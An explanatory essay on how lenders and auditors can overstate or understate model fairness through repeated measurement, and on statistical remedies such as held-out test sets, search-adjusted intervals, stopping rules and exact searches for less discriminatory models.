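A firm can make a model look less discriminatory than it is by measuring disparity many times and reporting the lowest result. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this *d-hacking*, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. An honest lender searching for its least discriminatory model also tends to pick one whose measured disparity is low partly by chance.

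### One lucky split

Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated the problem on 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area (HMDA) and on the German Credit data set. They trained four types of model, using Fairlearn to limit the disparity between men and women. One type was the support vector machine, which is trained to separate two classes by the widest margin. They split each data set at random ten times, with 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, and retrained every type of model on each split.

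The table gives the average disparity over the ten splits, in percentage points, and the disparity on the one split where logistic regression did best.

| Model type | HMDA, average | HMDA, best split for logistic regression | German Credit, average | German Credit, best split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
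| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression had the highest average disparity on both data sets, yet on one split of each it looked like the fairest choice. Similarly, of four neural network designs, the one with the highest average disparity on the mortgage data (10.8 points) had the lowest disparity on one split (0.7 points).

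These figures show that a split can be misleading but not how often, because the results for the other nine splits aren't reported separately. They also don't show why the score was so low. Each new split changes the training records, and therefore the model, and it also changes the people on whom the researchers test the model. A low score can come from a model that really is less discriminatory or from chance in who ended up in the test set.

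Chance alone could explain the German Credit results. If a single model accepted about 70% of applicants and had a true disparity of 8 points, its measured disparity would average 8.7 points on test sets of 100 men and 100 women. Across ten separate test sets, there would be about a 45% chance of measuring a disparity below 1 point at least once. The four averages are also so close together that logistic regression may not have been the worst model type.

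The mortgage result is harder to explain by luck. Those test sets held about 550 people. If half were women and the models approved about 80% of applicants, the standard error of one measurement would be 3.4 points, and the drop from 20.1 to 6.7 is almost four times that. The logistic regression trained on that split was therefore probably less discriminatory than the other nine. This would fit with Hays and colleagues' finding that training with Fairlearn made disparity vary more from model to model. Scoring that model on new people would have settled the matter, but the experiment didn't include that.

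### Choosing the people as well as the model

The lender with 100 candidates scores them all on one validation set, so it can't exploit errors that all the candidates share. A firm that chooses among splits can pick the one whose people make its model look best, so it benefits from the whole measurement error instead of only the part that differs between models.

Choosing the lowest of several test results for one model can understate disparity much more than choosing the lowest-scoring of several models on one test set. With 500 men and 500 women, the standard error of one model's disparity is about 3.1 percentage points. A firm that measures one model on ten such test sets and reports the lowest result will understate its disparity by 4.8 points on average. If the firm instead scores ten equally discriminatory models on one test set of that size, and any two of the models disagree on 10%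 of each group, the lowest score will understate the winner's disparity by 2.2 points on average. Choosing among models can also produce a real improvement, because candidates usually differ, whereas choosing among test sets leaves the model unchanged.

A firm can also improve a model's fairness score without changing the model. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe firms that test for discrimination by many attributes, such as age, sex and race, and report only the favorable results, or that try many definitions of fairness until the model satisfies one. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) kept the definition fixed and varied other decisions about how to evaluate a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The same model received very different fairness scores. A lender can rule out these methods by fixing the groups, the measure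 and the evaluation data before it trains any models, but the bias from choosing the candidate with the lowest score remains.

### A test set used once

The simplest remedy is to measure the selected model's disparity on people whose data was not used in the search. Suppose the lender scores its 100 candidates on 500 men and 500 women, and the winner has a disparity of 3 points. The lender then runs only the winner on 1,000 new people. It approves 58% of the men (290 of 500) and 52% of the women (260 of 500), a disparity of 6 points.

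Meding and Hagendorff calculate a 95% confidence interval by extending 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured disparity. The standard error here is 3.1 points, so the interval is 6 ± 6.2 points, or −0.2 to 12.2.

The rise from 3 to 6 is not evidence that anything went wrong. If the candidates' true disparities have a spread of 1.3 points and any two candidates disagree on 10% of each group, the winning score in a search of this size understates the true disparity by 2.6 points on average (the winner's curse). The lender should therefore have expected a true disparity of about 5.6. It should report the 6 without averaging it with the 3, because the 3 was selected as the lowest of 100 scores.

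Intervals calculated this way contain the true disparity about 95% of the time, no matter how many candidates the lender tried or how it searched. This remedy also requires less record-keeping than any other. But the interval is wide, and the lender would need about 4,700 people from each group to measure this model's disparity to within 2 points.

The interval also just includes zero, so the lender could truthfully say it found no statistically significant disparity. But almost any model would meet that standard on a small enough test set. Black, Gillis and Hall note that courts have long expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity isn't due to chance, and argue that firms claiming to be fair should face comparable scrutiny. Such firms should therefore have to show that a large disparity is unlikely. This lender can rule out a disparity above about 12 points, but not one of 10 points.

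The lender can use the same 1,000 people to compare the new model with its current one much more precisely. Suppose the current model has a disparity of 11 points on them, and the two models disagree on 10% of each group. The new model's disparity is 5 points lower, with a standard error of only 2.0 points, so the interval for the improvement runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points. The lender has good evidence that the new model is less discriminatory than the current one, although it doesn't know either model's disparity precisely.

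The test set doesn't show whether the winner was the best of the 100, since the lender didn't run the other 99 on it.

### Going back to the test set

Suppose a lender hoped for 3 points and got 6. If it then tries its second-best candidate on the same 1,000 people, then its third, and stops when one scores 3 or less, it has chosen a model by its test score, and the test set has become a second validation set.

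Suppose ten candidates all have a true disparity of 6 points. The chance that a particular one will have a measured disparity of 3 or less is about 17%, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 39%. The score the lender reports for the model that passed would be biased for the same reason as the original 3. The lender would also have gained nothing by switching to that model, because all ten have the same true disparity.

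The lender's selected model had the lowest validation score, and its test score of 6 was close to what the lender should have expected. The validation scores of the 100 candidates would average about 7.8 points in this example, so switching to a model further down the list would probably increase the true disparity.

The lender can test more than one model if it plans for this and widens its intervals. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Two models require 97.5% intervals, which widens each from ±6.2 to ±7.0 points. With ten models, each interval is ±8.8 points. The correction works if the lender fixes the list of models in advance. It also works if the lender learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass, because knowing only that earlier models failed doesn't help it tailor the next one to the test data. If the lender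 studies which women a model rejected and adjusts the next model accordingly, the correction no longer works, and the lender needs to test the next model on new people.

Good records make such reuse easier to detect. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that firms document every analysis they ran before the final one and register their testing plan in advance, as researchers do to prevent p-hacking. They also suggest that regulators test models on people whose data the firm has never seen. They warn that even a hidden test set can become less reliable if developers keep submitting models and learning the scores, so the regulator should replace it regularly or rotate several.

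### Repeating the split

Disparity measured on a single split depends a lot on chance, so Black, Gillis and Hall want firms to cross-validate it as routinely as they do accuracy. Averaging over ten splits would have kept a lender from concluding that logistic regression was the fairest type of model for the mortgage data.

But the average disparity of the ten logistic regressions, one from each split, is 20.1 points, which is a forecast for the next model trained the same way. It gives little information about the one that scored 6.7. A lender that will retrain its model every quarter needs the forecast, while a lender about to deploy a particular model needs to measure that model's disparity.

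Panero and colleagues draw the same distinction. A regulator who wants to know whether a procedure usually produces compliant models needs to see how fairness varies over repeated samples, while an analyst who wants to know whether one model complies needs to know how uncertain that model's fairness is, given the data at hand. They propose a nested *bootstrap* for the regulator's question, which imitates new samples by resampling the original records with replacement. In each round of the outer loop, the analyst draws one of these samples and splits it into training and validation parts. The inner loop consists of repeatedly resampling the training part, fitting a model, and measuring its fairness and accuracy on the validation part. The two loops together produce a distribution of fairness scores.

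They applied this to models that predict law students' grades and defendants' reoffending. Their training method limits unfairness, which they measure by how much of the model's predictions depends on race, sex and age. The models' actual unfairness scores were centered near the limit, but some exceeded it. So a developer who must stay below a threshold with high probability has to set the training limit below that threshold, and how far below depends on the data. The scores were more spread out for the 5,855 defendants than for the 20,800 students.

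To check a search for the least discriminatory model, the lender has to repeat the whole search. In each round it would train 100 candidates, choose the one with the lowest disparity on an inner validation set, and score only that one on people it had set aside for the round. The average of those scores is a fair estimate of the disparity to expect from a model chosen this way. If the lender instead chose one model first and then averaged its scores over many splits of the same data, the average would include people whose data had been used to choose the model.

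Panero and colleagues draw the bootstrap sample before they split it, so copies of one person's record can end up in both the training and validation parts. With an 80/20 split, about 55% of the validation records would have a copy in the training part. This overlap should do little harm to their regressions, which have about a dozen predictors, but a deep decision tree could memorize those people's records. A lender can avoid the problem by assigning people to the two parts before resampling.

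Repeating the split can't make up for a small sample either, because every split reuses the same applicants. If those applicants are unusual, every split will be too. The results from ten splits are also not independent, so a standard error that assumes they are will usually be too small. Even careful methods can disagree. When Panero and colleagues compared ways of putting intervals around the effects of race, sex and age, the method that came closest to its nominal accuracy for linear regression was the less accurate one for logistic regression. A third method produced intervals about 20 times too long.

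### Intervals that allow for the search

A lender that can't spare people for a test set can instead correct the selected model's validation score. In the example with 100 candidates and 1,000 people, an ordinary 95% interval around that score would contain the model's true disparity only about 88% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction works here too. If the lender makes the intervals wide enough that all 100 probably contain their true values at once, then the winner's interval probably does too, whichever candidate wins. The correction allows for the worst possible combination of errors, but the candidates are all scored on the same people, so they share much of their error. A lender that estimates the correlation between the errors can use a narrower interval. The table gives the half-width of each interval for the winner among 100 candidates, in percentage points, when each group contains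 half the people.

| Interval | 1,000 people in the validation set | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring the search | 6.2 (too short) | 4.4 (too short) |
| Bonferroni | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Allowing for shared errors | 9.2 | 6.5 |

A lender with 2,000 people could use 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, which gives an interval of ±6.2 points. Or it could use all 2,000 for validation and correct the result for the number of candidates, which gives ±6.5. The second plan is almost as precise, and it leads to a better choice, since the average true gain from the search rises from 2.2 points to 2.6. But the lender has to account for every candidate. If developers looked at validation scores and built new models in response, nobody knows how many candidates to correct for, whereas a test set is still valid.

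Zrnic and Fithian make the correction less conservative by concentrating on candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. For each possible set of true values, their *zoom correction* gives candidates close to the best a narrow margin of error and those far behind a wide one. The wide margins use up hardly any of the permitted error rate. The winner's interval contains all the values compatible with the scores. For disparity, it extends further upward than downward because the winner's score is more likely to be too low. If the winner is far ahead of the rest, the interval shrinks to the ordinary one.

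This method helps little if a lender only retrains one type of model. The version that makes no assumptions about how errors are related gives a shorter interval than Bonferroni only if some candidate's Bonferroni interval lies entirely above the winner's. With 1,000 people, that candidate's score must be about 22 points above the winner's, and 100 retrained models rarely differ by so much. The method helps more when the pool includes very different types of model or the validation set is large. Another version uses the relationship between the errors, as in the last row of the table.

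Another method, "inference on winners" by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, is based on how a candidate's score would vary across only those data sets on which that candidate wins. Used alone, this gives extremely wide intervals when several candidates are nearly tied, as they usually are for a lender. Andrews and his co-authors therefore combine it with intervals that cover all the candidates at once. Zrnic and Fithian think this hybrid is typically the most precise option when the errors follow a bell curve and the analyst can estimate how the errors are related. A lender can estimate this if it has every candidate's decisions on the same people.

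Zrnic and Fithian's method can also produce a list of candidates that probably includes the true best one. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, it left six models that might have the highest true win rate, compared with nine under a Bonferroni correction. A lender's list would be much longer. By comparing candidates person by person, the lender could rule out only those that scored at least 6.6 points above the winner, which would leave about 80 of the 100. A validation set of this size can support the claim that the winner beats a typical candidate, but it falls far short of showing that the winner is the best of those tried.

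### Testing whether a better model exists

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether any permitted alternative to a firm's current model would have less disparity and be more accurate for both groups. The analyst can choose the definitions of disparity and accuracy, require improvements of a certain size, and exclude models the firm couldn't use for legal or practical reasons.

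The analyst first divides the data at random, for example in half. The analyst can use any search method on the first half, including the lender's search among 100 candidates. The analyst then compares the winning model with the current one on the second half and calculates three *p-values*, one for disparity and one for accuracy in each of the two groups. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if there were no real improvement. The analyst uses the largest of the three, because the new model has to be better in all three respects.

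The analyst repeats the whole process on several random divisions and takes the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false positive to at most 5%, the median has to be below 2.5%. The threshold is stricter because the divisions share data. If no improvement exists, each division has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 2.5%, so on average at most 2.5% of the divisions give one. The median is below 2.5% only when at least half of the divisions give such a p-value. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average would be above 2.5%.

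Repeating the split also makes cheating harder. An analyst who needs only one favorable split can keep trying until one appears. With ten independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Real splits of one data set overlap, which lowers that figure, but the analyst still has an incentive to keep trying. Auerbach and colleagues model this as a game between a policymaker and an analyst who wants to find an improvement even where there is none. They prove that the median rule is harder to manipulate if the number of splits is large enough. When the splits' results are independent, seven splits are enough at the 5% level.

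Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to data on 48,784 patients from a hospital algorithm that enrolls the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a special care program. They measured disparity as the difference in sickness between enrolled Black and white patients, not the difference in selection rates. Enrolled Black patients had on average between 1.2 and 1.6 more chronic illnesses than enrolled white patients, depending on the split, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. Random forests trained to predict illness cut the gap to between 0.1 and 0.4 and enrolled sicker patients in both groups. The median p-value was 0.0001. They also established that disparity could be reduced by 64% without any loss of accuracy.

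A positive result shows that a better model exists and that the search method can find one. It doesn't identify which model to use, because each split produced a different winner. To choose a replacement, Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search again on all the data, but this leaves the lender no fresh data for measuring the replacement's disparity.

A negative result can mean that no better model exists, that the search was too weak to find one, or that there was too little data to confirm the improvement. Too little data is a serious problem for a lender whose new model is less discriminatory but only as accurate as the old one. With 500 people per group and models that disagree on 10% of them, the new model's measured accuracy would have to be about 2.8 percentage points higher in each group to pass. The test allows the lender to avoid this requirement by stating in advance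 how much accuracy it would give up. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the test will detect an improvement given enough data, but their proof assumes that the new model's disparity doesn't shrink to zero. The test still performed reasonably well in their simulations of perfectly fair models.

Liu and Molinari's *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) offers a related test that needs no search. It defines fairness by how errors fall on the two groups, estimates the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve with the available information, and tests whether the current model achieves one of them. If it doesn't, a less discriminatory alternative exists. Auerbach and colleagues note that this method covers all possible algorithms and can't handle a limit such as the hospital's 3%. It could therefore find room for improvement that no usable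 model would achieve.

### When the population changes

All these checks use data from the same population as the training and validation data. Random splits of that data can't be used to detect that future applicants will be different, because the parts resemble one another.

Suppose a model approves 80% of people with long credit histories and 30% of people with short ones. Among last year's applicants, 20% of women and 15% of men had short histories, so the model approved 70% of women and 72.5% of men. Then the lender advertises to younger customers, and among the new applicants 35% of women and 20% of men have short histories. The model now approves 62.5% of women and 70% of men. The disparity has grown from 2.5 percentage points to 7.5, although the approval rates for long and short histories have not changed.

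In their second experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models in one place and then applied them in another. They moved the mortgage models from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, to a more rural part of the region, and the models that predict income from census data from California to Tennessee. The table gives disparities in percentage points.

| Model type | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
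|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

All eight models had a higher disparity in the new place. The model with the lowest disparity also changed, from random forest to support vector machine on the mortgage data and from support vector machine to logistic regression on the income data.

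Changes in which model ranked first are weaker evidence than the increases in disparity. The top two models were only 0.1 points apart in Suffolk County and 0.3 in California, and the researchers measured each model only once, without confidence intervals. More data from the original place might have reversed the order of either pair. If half of the about 3,400 people in the Tennessee test were women, the error in each increase on the income data would be roughly 2 points. The support vector machine's disparity rose by 8 points and logistic regression's by 6, though the decision tree's increase of 2.4 could be due to chance.

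Selection helped in one of the two moves but not in the other. A lender that chose the random forest in Suffolk County would have had a disparity of 5.9 points in the rural area, which is 3.3 points more than the best model there but less than half the average of the four. Choosing the support vector machine in California would have led to a disparity of 11.5 points in Tennessee, slightly worse than the four-model average of 11.0. A low score in one population may therefore be no guide to the ranking in another.

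Monitoring accuracy would not have helped either. On the mortgage data, all four models were more accurate in the rural area than in Suffolk County. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 82% to 92% while its disparity rose by 22 points.

Developers have methods for making fairness carry over to a new population, but Black, Gillis and Hall describe practical obstacles. Some methods need a complete causal model of the data, others need data from the new population, and some protect against so many possible changes that the model becomes much less accurate. An easier check is to split the data by time or place instead of at random. The lender could train and choose its model on older applications and test it on the most recent ones, or hold out a whole region. This shows how the model performed under one past change, which may or may not resemble the next. Regulators could go further by running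 the model on a hypothetical population that the firm hasn't seen, which Black, Gillis and Hall call discrimination stress testing.

After deployment, the lender can measure selection rates on real applicants as soon as the model has decided on them. It can also run the candidate models it rejected on the same applicants to see whether the ranking has changed. If it then switches to the model with the lowest disparity on those applicants, they have become a validation set, and the lender will need the next group of applicants to test its new choice.

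## When enough models have been tried

A lender can always train one more model, and it might be less discriminatory than all the others. Hays and colleagues quote an objection from a 2022 post on a financial services blog that nobody had proposed any limit on the search. Regulators have been no more precise about when to stop training. In 2020 the US housing department stressed that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 it added that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more.

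Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule under which the lender keeps training models until it can show that the next model's expected improvement is worth less than the cost of training it.

### The value of one more model

Let c be the cost of training a model and b the value the lender places on reducing disparity by one percentage point. Another model is worth training if it would reduce true disparity by more than c/b points on average. Hays and colleagues call this threshold γ. If a model costs $50 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction at $1,000, γ is 0.05 points.

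The expected reduction is the product of two numbers:

expected gain = chance that the next model beats the current best × average improvement if it does

With a 2% chance of an improvement that averages half a point, the expected gain is 0.01 points, and the lender in this example should stop. In practice the lender knows neither number, so it needs an upper limit on each.

The average improvement is limited because a disparity can't fall below zero. No model can reduce a 5-point disparity by more than 5 points.

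The chance of beating the current best depends only on how the best model ranks among all those the training procedure could produce. If it is in the lowest 1%, the next model has at most a 1% chance of beating it. The lender doesn't know this rank either, but the best of many random draws is unlikely to rank badly, whatever the distribution of disparities looks like. After t models, for t of at least 2, the limit on the chance is

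p(t) = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the risk the lender accepts that the limit will be wrong at some point in the search. The lender stops at the first t for which

lowest measured disparity × p(t) ≤ γ

The table uses a δ of 0.05 and a lowest measured disparity of 5 points.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next is better | Limit on that chance | Limit on the expected gain, in points |
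|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05 |

### Why the limit holds at every step

A lender that committed in advance to training exactly 100 models could use a lower limit of 3.0% with the same confidence. But a lender that checks after every model, and can stop whenever it likes the answer, has many chances to be misled. If it recalculated the simpler limit after each model, the limit would have about a 40% chance of being too low at least once in the first 100. The formula for p(t) keeps this risk to 5% over the whole search, however long it lasts.

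The proof works like a betting game. Before each new model, a gambler bets that its disparity won't be in the lowest 1% of those the training procedure produces. At fair odds, the gambler's money grows by about 1% after each correct bet and is all lost after the first wrong one. Gamblers making the same kind of bet for every percentage from 0 to 100 share a starting stake of $1 equally. If the best of many models still ranks badly, some gamblers will have won every bet and the total will be large. By Ville's inequality, the total in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The formula gives the rank at which the total would be exactly $20. Because the inequality covers the whole game, the limit holds at every t at once.

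The lender therefore doesn't have to choose γ or the number of models in advance. Its developers and compliance staff can look at the results so far and decide whether the remaining gain is worth pursuing. Hays and colleagues also suggest using the rule in reverse, to infer from where a firm stopped how much it valued reducing disparity.

### How cautious the rule is

A lender that follows the rule can keep searching long after it is worthwhile. For a lender with 2,000 people per group and a spread of 1.3 points, the average gain from the 101st candidate is about 0.004 points under the signal-and-noise model, whereas the limit is 0.37 if the lowest score is 5. With a γ of 0.05, this lender should stop after about a dozen models, but under the rule it would train about 985 if its lowest score stayed at 5.

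At $50 each, the 985 models would cost about $49,000, while removing the entire 5-point disparity would be worth only $5,000 to this lender. Changing the prices wouldn't close this gap, because by the time the rule stops a long search, the lender has spent roughly ln(t/δ) times the value of eliminating the measured disparity, or about ten times for 985 models. The expense may not matter when training is very cheap. Hays and colleagues estimate that their own small models cost about $0.00004 each, so a thousand would cost four cents.

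The lender can stop searching sooner under stronger assumptions. If models do not become more common as disparity approaches zero, the average improvement is at most half the current disparity, and the lender in the example could stop after about 450 models. If the lender knows that no model can have a disparity below 3 points, a model at 5 points can improve by at most 2. But the lender has to justify these assumptions before the search.

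Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the average improvement from the models themselves. This requires 74 models just to set a baseline when δ is 0.05, and it takes up part of the permitted risk of error. In their tests, the resulting limits were slightly looser than the simple ones. For very long searches, they also derived a sharper limit on the chance of improvement. It shrinks in proportion to (ln ln t)/t instead of (ln t)/t, and they showed that no valid limit can shrink much faster.

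### The assumption that finite data require

The lender sees only measured disparities, so the argument so far gives a limit only on the next reduction in measured disparity. To apply the limit to true disparity, Hays and colleagues use the earlier assumption that the winner's curse doesn't shrink on average from one winner to the next, which they call a *non-decreasing selection effect*.

Suppose the current winner has a measured disparity of 5 points and a true disparity of 6, so its winner's curse is 1 point. A new model has a measured disparity of 4, for a measured gain of 1 point. If the new model's winner's curse is 1.5 points, its true disparity is 5.5 and the true gain is only 0.5. If its winner's curse is 0.2 points, its true disparity is 4.2 and the true gain is 1.8, which is larger than the measured gain, so a limit on the measured gain doesn't limit the true gain in this case.

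The inequality in the paper's formula for the assumption is the wrong way round. The formula requires that the winner's curse not grow, but the proof requires that it not shrink, which is also what the assumption's name implies.

### How the rule performed

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the pools of 5,000 models described earlier. Because they knew every model's true disparity, they could compare the limit with the actual expected gain. For each combination of data set and model type, they simulated 225,000 searches of 100 models.

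After about 60 models, trying one more reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point in every combination, and in several the reduction was already tiny after fewer than ten. The rule generally stopped tens of models too late. It did worse for logistic regression and on the HMDA mortgage data, where high disparities make the limit on the average improvement very loose.

When the researchers applied the rule to true disparities, with no measurement noise, the limit failed in fewer than ten searches in total. When they applied it to measured disparities, the limit failed in far more than the permitted 5% of searches. The table shows the share of searches in which the limit failed, meaning that the actual expected gain exceeded it at least once.

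| Model type | Adult | Folktables | HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6% | 16.1% | 0% |
| Random forest | 7.7% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Logistic regression with Fairlearn | 21.9% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Random forest with Fairlearn | 27.3% | 48.4% | 4.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees with Fairlearn | 14.6% | 47.5% | 0% |

These figures are too low if some searches would have failed after the 100th model.

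Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to violations of the selection-effect assumption, which they say arose because the pools were finite and one model's luck was used in place of an average. Failures nearly vanished without noise, which supports part of this explanation because it shows that the formula for p(t) isn't at fault. Nobody has yet tested whether the failures disappear with a more realistic pool. They might not disappear for a lender whose models take only a few distinct forms.

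The failures were also most common where disparities were small. The limit is proportional to the lowest score, so it leaves little room for error when that score is close to zero. If the lowest of 100 scores is 0.2 points, the limit on the next gain is 0.015. Suppose the winner's score was low by luck, and a model that beat it would have a true disparity 2 points lower than the winner's on average. A 1% chance of finding such a model then gives an expected gain of 0.02 points, which is over the limit. A lender whose search appears to have nearly eliminated disparity should therefore be especially careful about relying on the rule.

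### What the certificate leaves open

A lender that stops according to the rule can show a court or regulator that the next model probably wasn't worth training, but this isn't evidence that the selected model is the best of those tried. The rule uses only the lowest score and the number of models, so two lenders with the same lowest score after 100 models get the same certificate, even if one has a hit rate of 44% and the other 12%.

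Stopping the search also doesn't show that the lowest validation score is accurate. If all the candidates have the same true disparity, the rule will eventually stop the search, which is correct because training more models can't reduce the disparity. But the lowest score will still understate that disparity, and the lender needs a test set to find that out.

The certificate is also weak evidence about the gain from a longer search. A limit of 0.37 points on the next model allows a gain of up to 37 points from the next hundred, which is more than the entire disparity. In the signal-and-noise model, the lender with 2,000 people per group would gain only about 0.3 points from a second hundred candidates, but the rule can't establish this.

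Finally, the guarantee covers only a training procedure that the lender fixed in advance. The procedure can include a random choice among learning algorithms or settings, but the lender can't adjust it in response to earlier results. Hays and colleagues see the rule as one part of a larger search. Once a lender has shown that further retraining would help little, it can try other methods, such as looking for low-disparity models directly.

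### Optimizing for low disparity

How much a direct search could gain depends on which models count as available. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* counts every possible assignment of approvals and denials to the N people in a data set as a model, which gives 2^N models. Under certain conditions, its methods efficiently find the assignment with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough, and in its experiments this assignment is much fairer than a typical one. But some of these models may be impossible to train, and a list of decisions about N people doesn't provide a rule for deciding about anyone else. The result is therefore an upper limit on what a search could achieve on those data, and it guarantees nothing about new applicants.

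Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, search among models a lender could use. Their algorithm, FaiRS, minimizes disparity subject to a limit on prediction error, such as 1% above the current model's error. It sets a penalty for exceeding the limit, trains a model to minimize disparity plus that penalty, adjusts the penalty and repeats. The output is a random mixture of models, which they can reduce to at most two models.

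FaiRS guarantees that, with high probability, its mixture's disparity in the population exceeds the lowest that any permitted mixture could achieve by no more than an error that shrinks as the data grow. At best, quadrupling the number of people from each group halves that error. The guarantee limits the shortfall from the best model available, including models nobody trained, whereas the shortfall in a random search is measured against the best model tried.

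The guarantee is possible because Coston and colleagues restrict the search to fairly simple types of model. A simple type can't fit all the random variation in a sample, so with enough data the measured disparities of all its models will be close to the true ones at the same time. Some standard forms of regression are simple enough. With models that are too flexible to qualify, the algorithm still finds a good solution on the training data, but the guarantee no longer applies to new people. The guarantee also leaves out constants, so a lender can't convert it into percentage points.

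In their experiments, the reductions persisted in people not used to find the models. The researchers predicted reoffending from age and prior offenses, using half of a set of Florida defendants to find models about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. On the other half, the difference between Black and white defendants' average scores ranged from −0.06 for the model that minimized it to 0.12 for the one that maximized it, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS. However, equal average scores don't ensure equal selection rates once a lender applies a cutoff.

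Coston and colleagues also address the problem that lenders observe repayment only for the people they lent to. Using 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, they predicted outcomes for the applicants without loans and included them in the search. On held-out applicants, this reduced the disparity between richer and poorer regions with little change in predictive performance. Measuring disparity only among people with loans made every method look fairer than it was. This test used simulated funding decisions and defaults. The corresponding guarantee assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true chance of default.

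### Exact search for linear models

In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) object that a lender couldn't deploy a random mixture because rejected applicants could keep applying until they were approved. They search instead for a single linear model, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant and approves the applicant if the total is above a cutoff.

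Their method treats the search as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the model misclassifies each person. A solver looks for the weights that minimize disparity without raising either the share of good borrowers the model denies or the share of defaulters it approves. The solver reports the lowest disparity found so far and a lower limit on the disparity any linear model could achieve. When the two are equal, the lender has proof that no linear model does better on those data.

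The proof doesn't extend to new people. Gillis and colleagues trained each current model on 60% of the data, searched for an alternative on another 20% (the audit data), and tested the alternative on the remaining 20%. They ran 18 audits, six on each of three data sets, with logistic regressions and random forests as the current models. In 14 of them, the solver proved the alternative optimal within an hour. The table averages the results for each data set. Disparity here is the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers denied or, in the income data, the share of high earners missed. The method can also minimize the gap in approval rates.

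| Data set | People in the audit data | Reduction on audit data, in points | Reduction on test data | Alternative's disparity on audit data | On test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | about 2,100 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| German Credit | about 200 | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Adult income | about 6,500 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

On German Credit, four fifths of the apparent reduction in disparity disappeared on the test data. An exact search covers every possible set of weights, so on 200 people it can find one that fits them almost perfectly by chance. The reduction on Adult was slightly larger on the test data, but only because the current models happened to have little disparity on the audit data.

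Gillis and colleagues report that the alternative had less disparity than the current model on test data in 15 of the 18 audits, and they attribute this to the simplicity of linear models. The limits on errors held much less often. Only two of the 18 alternatives had both error rates at or below the current model's on the test data. In one German Credit audit, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the current model, which a lender that tested only disparity would have missed. Gillis and colleagues advise confirming results on a test set, and they treat an alternative found this way as a reason to revisit the model's development, not as a model to adopt.

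A lender can also use the solver in its defense, to prove that no linear model meets the requirements with meaningfully less disparity. This proof is stronger than the stopping rule's certificate in one respect, because it covers every linear model instead of only the next one. But it applies only to the audit data, and a non-linear model or one with other input variables might still do better. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) extends exact search to other simple types of model, namely scoring systems and decision diagrams. It also warns that strict requirements for accuracy or simplicity can disadvantage a protected group.

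### Estimating what a large model could achieve

A rejected applicant who sues usually can't run these searches, especially if the lender's model is very large. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating the *frontier*, the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. If the lender's model is well above the frontier, a less discriminatory model with the same error should exist, even if nobody has trained one.

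The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties on disparity, plots their errors and disparities on test data, and fits a curve to the best of them. The curve has the form

lowest error at disparity Δ = B + h(Δ)

B depends on the model's size, N, and the number of training examples, D, while h has the same shape for models of every size. Borrowing from research on large language models, Cen and colleagues assume that B falls toward a constant as N and D grow, at rates set by powers of 1/N and 1/D. The plaintiff can then enter the size of the lender's model and read off its frontier. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, N and D, but no access to the model.

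The curve has seven constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough to fit it, though they recommend more. With only seven, no results would be left to check the fit. They derive the formula for an idealized population in which an applicant's other characteristics are unrelated to group membership. The curves still fitted well in experiments that relaxed this condition. However, those experiments used simulated data and varied only the size of the model, and several different sets of constants fitted about equally well.

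They describe the method as conservative, because the best models in a small search are rarely the best possible, so the true frontier should be lower than the estimate. But the plaintiff picks the models with the lowest error and disparity on a finite test set, and some of them will have scored well by luck. This winner's curse makes the estimated frontier too optimistic. The plaintiff could reduce the bias by choosing the models on one set of data and plotting their results on another, but errors in extending the curve to a much larger model would remain.

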